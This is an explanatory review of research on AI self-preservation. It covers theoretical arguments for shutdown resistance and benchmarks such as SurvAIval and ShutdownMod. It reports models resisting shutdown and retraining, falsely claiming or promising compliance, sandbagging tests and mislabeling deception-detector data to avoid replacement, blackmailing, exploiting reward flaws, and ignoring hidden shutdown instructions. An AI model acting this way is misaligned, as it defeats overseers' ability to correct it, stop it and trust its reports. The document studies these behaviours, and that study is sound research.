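An AI agent may resist shutdown even if no process has ever selected it for survival. If it can reach its goal only while it is running, staying on helps it reach that goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-protection would therefore appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless their designers explicitly counteracted it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a program whose goal is to play good chess. The program should try to stay on, because it can't play once someone has turned it off.

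The argument does not depend on copying, mutation or competition. Unlike the programs in a soup, an agent built on a language model can have a goal, read that someone plans to replace it, and perhaps use its tools to interfere.

### Ten end states

Suppose an agent can shut down, which always leads to the same end state, or stay on, which lets it reach any of nine others. Each end state has a reward, and the agent chooses the one with the highest. If the ten rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best in 90% of draws. Staying on is usually better because it leaves the agent more end states to choose from, even though none of the rewards is for survival itself.

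Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If such an agent can settle somewhere other than shutdown, then for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. In the example, if all ten rewards differ, nine tenths of the rearrangements favour staying on. The paper also applies the result to Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

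The 90% depends heavily on how the end states are counted. If the nine states differed only in ways that didn't affect the reward, staying on would be best in only half of the draws. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If shutdown led to 81 such states instead of one, the same calculation would favour shutdown in 90% of draws. But adding ways to count sheep seems unlikely to make a real agent more inclined to enter Dreamland.

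Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage an agent to seek power. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument to trained agents in new situations, but it also relies on swapping rewards between states.

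Even if staying on would help an agent, the agent may have other goals that matter more. Money helps people achieve many things, as Thorstad notes, but most would not rob a bank to get it. The argument therefore shows that an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, but not how much weight a particular agent will give that reason.

### When an agent would leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to benefit a human but may be unsure what the human prefers. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

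Suppose the robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Its choices have these expected values:

- Act without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let a human decide who always judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Letting the human decide is best because the human will stop the action only if it is harmful. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of letting them decide falls to 8 − 12e, which is still higher than the value of acting at once if e is below a third.

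A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gets 10 by acting and an average of 10 × (1 − e) by waiting, where e is the chance that the human wrongly switches it off. Any chance of human error makes bypassing the switch the better choice for the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A 2025 follow-up, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise finds that a robot dealing with a human who is not fully rational will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

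The robot in this game resists shutdown for the human's sake and places no value on its own survival. An experiment that records only whether an agent stayed on would not distinguish this robot from one protecting itself.

### SurvAIval

In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models from six developers in 142 scenarios where the agent must make a decision about itself. They define self-preservation essentially as it is defined here, and apply it to an agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining.

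In a typical scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent finds a fault in its own dose checks. Its tools show that reporting the fault will get it deactivated, and a simulated human then leaves the decision to the agent. All 46 basic scenarios include eight pressures towards self-preservation, such as permanent deletion or the absence of anyone reviewing the agent's actions. For 12 of them, Zhang and colleagues wrote eight variants that each reduce one pressure.

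They score each episode in two ways:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the record of tool use and rates self-preservation from 0 to 3. A score of 1 means that the agent hesitated or protested and then complied, and 3 means that it refused or defeated the outcome.
2. Fixed rules check the record of tool use to see whether the required outcome happened.

Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and the required outcome did not happen in 70% of those cases. The self-preservation rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the nine types of decision, the rate was highest, at 69%, when the agent had to give up access or computing power, and all 15 models showed some self-preservation in those scenarios. Requests to accept shutdown, which earlier research had studied most, ranked near the middle.

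Someone reading only the conversation would have missed many of the self-preservation cases. In 35% of cases, the agent promised to take the required step but never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. All of these cases, about 43% of the total after rounding, looked like compliance. In another 13%, the agent used the expected tool but changed what it submitted, for example by leaving important information out of a report. The agent's words matched its actions in only the remaining 43%.

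The scoring seems fairly reliable, since two judge models agreed 96% of the time on whether an episode showed self-preservation, and the main judge also agreed well with human ratings. But the overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the basic scenarios to encourage self-preservation. The definition is also broad. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, showed self-preservation in 61% of episodes, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had delegated the decision, though many people would want an agent to do that.

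With all eight pressures present, the agent's self-preservation blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes. In 10% of all episodes, the agent showed self-preservation and cited its own fate as the reason, and in 12% it cited the task. To show which pressures mattered, the table gives the change in percentage points when a variant reduced one of them.

| Change to the scenario | Self-preservation that blocked the outcome | Cases citing the agent's fate | Cases citing the task |
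|---|---|---|---|
| The agent faces restriction instead of permanent deletion | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| The work will get done without the agent | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| The human directs the agent's first checks | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| The human puts people at risk first | −7 | +1 | −6 |
| A better successor is ready | −5 (not significant) | −1 | −3 |
| An outside reviewer receives the full record | −4 (not significant) | 0 | −3 |

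With results from all models combined, lowering the stakes from deletion to restriction had the largest effect, halving the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome. The share fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Ordinary requests to stop

Agents almost always stop routine work when they receive a shutdown request they can verify. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models how they would continue. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The models could use a digital signature to check whether a request came from the authorised operator.

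They failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate of self-preservation in SurvAIval, failed to comply at most 1.1% of the time on any of the three. SurvAIval and ShutdownMod measure different things. In SurvAIval, the agent is told it faces deletion and left to make the decision, and even brief protests count as self-preservation, whereas in ShutdownMod it receives a direct order. The large difference between Gemini's rates on the two benchmarks is still good evidence that self-preservation depends heavily on the situation.

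Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tasks without giving the agent any way to check who had sent the request. In another test, they hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and other data that the agent had to read. The correct response in that test was to carry on with the task.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
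|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify, but none of the ones it could verify. It also ignored all but one of the hidden requests. Much of what looks like resistance to shutdown may therefore be caution about who is asking. Caution doesn't explain every case, because some agents confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine and still carried on. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to comply followed a successful check.

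These tests record only a model's immediate response to a request. An agent that had manipulated its operator into never sending a request would count as fully compliant.

### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a setting closer to a soup. Their simulation is based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of simple agents competing for food on a grid. Agents use up energy and die when it runs out. They can reproduce, share energy, or kill one another to get it. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents how they could die and that they could "attack and kill" others to get energy, but didn't tell them to survive or give them any other goal.

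In one experiment, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. Adding one sentence that called the situation a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%.

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. GPT-4o's attacks would then have fallen from five in six trials to one in six. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time.

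GPT-4o attacked less once it was told that it was playing a game, which Masumori and Ikegami suggest shows a genuine survival instinct. The model could equally have been continuing a familiar kind of survival story, with the extra sentence suggesting a different kind. Masumori and Ikegami also treat attacking, sharing and reproducing as forms of survival-oriented behaviour, so hardly any sensible behaviour would have counted against their conclusion that all the models showed it.

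In another experiment, the agents had to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when they had to cross a poison zone that the prompt described as lethal. Three other models complied every time on both paths, but made only about half as much progress through the poison as on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that refused to enter may therefore have done so to protect itself, or because it could not complete the task if it died.

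The eight models date from late 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones have superseded them all. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) describes a simulation that also used an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sixteen agents had to gather food, and Pasichnyk varied how much they needed each turn. The agents made 11 or 12 trades when they needed little food and 29 when they needed a moderate amount, but 8 at the highest level in the main series, where most of them soon died.

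Scarcity didn't make these agents more aggressive. Attacks made up roughly 12 or 13% of all actions when food needs were lowest and about 9% when they were highest. The two Claude models in the Sugarscape-style study never attacked in the trials without food, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked often in this simulation even when food was easier to get. Agents never attacked in another version, where they needed little food but had to persuade others to reproduce with them. That version also had a smaller grid and fewer turns, and Pasichnyk ran most settings only once, so these results are weak evidence about what causes aggression.

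### Shortcuts and tampering

AI agents also take shortcuts when their own survival is not at stake. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models unfamiliar problems in an environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model still searched for answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. Searching this way leaves the test unchanged, so it is not tampering.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to change a task's constraints so that they could succeed, especially in harder versions. Across all the models tested, the share of attempts with any kind of exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

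In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played a series of text games that contained a deliberate flaw. Three learned to exploit it, often after several games, and once a model had exploited it, it almost always did so again. The other two never exploited it in this set-up. The earlier success stays in the text that the model reads before each move, which is enough to explain the repetition without selection among variants.

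Tampering can also protect the agent that does it. In one SurvAIval scenario, agents labelled transcripts that would be used to train a deception detector. They labelled deceptive transcripts as honest in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor them, compared with 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

In another scenario, agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in 5% when the score had no consequences. Unlike the programs that passed Ofria's filter in Avida, the language models could read about the consequences of a high score.

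### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. It did so in 55.1% of the samples where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. This doesn't show that the belief caused the difference, because the model reached its own conclusion about the situation in each sample.

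Agents in SurvAIval often recognised that they were being tested, but this didn't prevent self-preservation. Zhang and colleagues had the written reasoning of three models for some episodes. Kimi K3 described the situation as a probable test in 95% of them and still showed self-preservation in 29%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5% and 34%. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Test recognition is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of self-preservation, but a model that knows it is in a test may be playing a role, and its behaviour may not carry over to real use.

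More realistic tests could reduce this problem. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The judges gave transcripts based on benchmark tasks scores of about 95% or higher, and those based on real developers' sessions an average of 79%. Transcripts from real use scored 81%, so the judges could not reliably distinguish the more realistic tests from real use. The models under test might be better or worse than the judges at telling them apart.

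### Which explanations the experiments separate

Agents may resist shutdown because they are trying to finish a task, because they learned from human writing full of characters who fight to survive, because training rewarded them for finishing tasks, or because the scenario is confusing. These explanations overlap. For example, a model could have learned from human writing that people who care about their work refuse to abandon it. The most useful experiments change one feature of a scenario at a time.

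The signature check in ShutdownMod tests whether agents resist shutdown because they are unsure who sent the request. On Terminal-Bench, six of the seven models resisted less when they could check the sender, so this uncertainty probably caused much of the resistance. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which clearer instructions to allow shutdown reduced sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it. Other features of a scenario can also produce apparent self-preservation. In SurvAIval, some agents ended the conversation too early because of limited ability, and the simulated human never objected when an agent stalled.

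SurvAIval's paired scenarios, which keep the decision the same but change who or what would be harmed, better separate concern for the task from concern for the agent. When a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes. The rate rose to 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of some notes. In another pair, agents protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut in 64% of episodes and themselves in 51%, though this difference could be due to chance. In both pairs, much of the resistance seems to have been for the sake of other people or the work.

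The knowledge test and the deception detector point the other way, since agents cheated more when the result would affect them. This doesn't show that they valued survival for its own sake. A deleted agent can't finish its work, so an agent that cared only about its task could also cheat to avoid deletion. If that were the whole explanation, having a better successor ready should have removed most of the resistance. It reduced the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome by only 5 percentage points, which could be chance. Lowering the stakes had a much larger effect and reduced only the cases in which agents cited their own fate. Concern for the task is therefore unlikely to explain everything, if the agents believed what they were told about their successor.

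Imitation of human text could explain the remaining cases. Masumori and Ikegami favour this view, and Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers raised it as a possible reason why models protect one another from shutdown. This explanation fits the effects of calling a simulation a game and of threatening deletion, since characters in stories also react more strongly to death than to a demotion. But it fits almost any human-like behaviour, so it is hard to test by changing the scenario. A better test would train otherwise identical models with and without stories about people and machines fighting for survival.

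Training that rewards finishing would explain why agents often carry on without giving a reason. When agents in ShutdownMod could not verify a shutdown request, 77% of the responses that failed to comply continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay. Some agents also treated a warning about their computing budget as a reason to work faster, although the warning included an instruction to stop. Gui likewise argues that models search for answers because this shortcut worked in training environments that leaked them. That would explain why they kept searching where there were no answers to find.

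Results are mixed on whether agents resist more as they near the end of a task, as a habit of finishing might lead them to do. Failures to comply rose from 0.3% early in the SWE-bench recordings to 1.2% near the end, peaked around the middle on Terminal-Bench and stayed about level on SWE-chat. Testing the same model before and after it was trained to complete tasks would show more directly whether that training caused the resistance. If it did, the resistance would come from selection for completed tasks, which doesn't require agents that resist shutdown to leave more copies of themselves.
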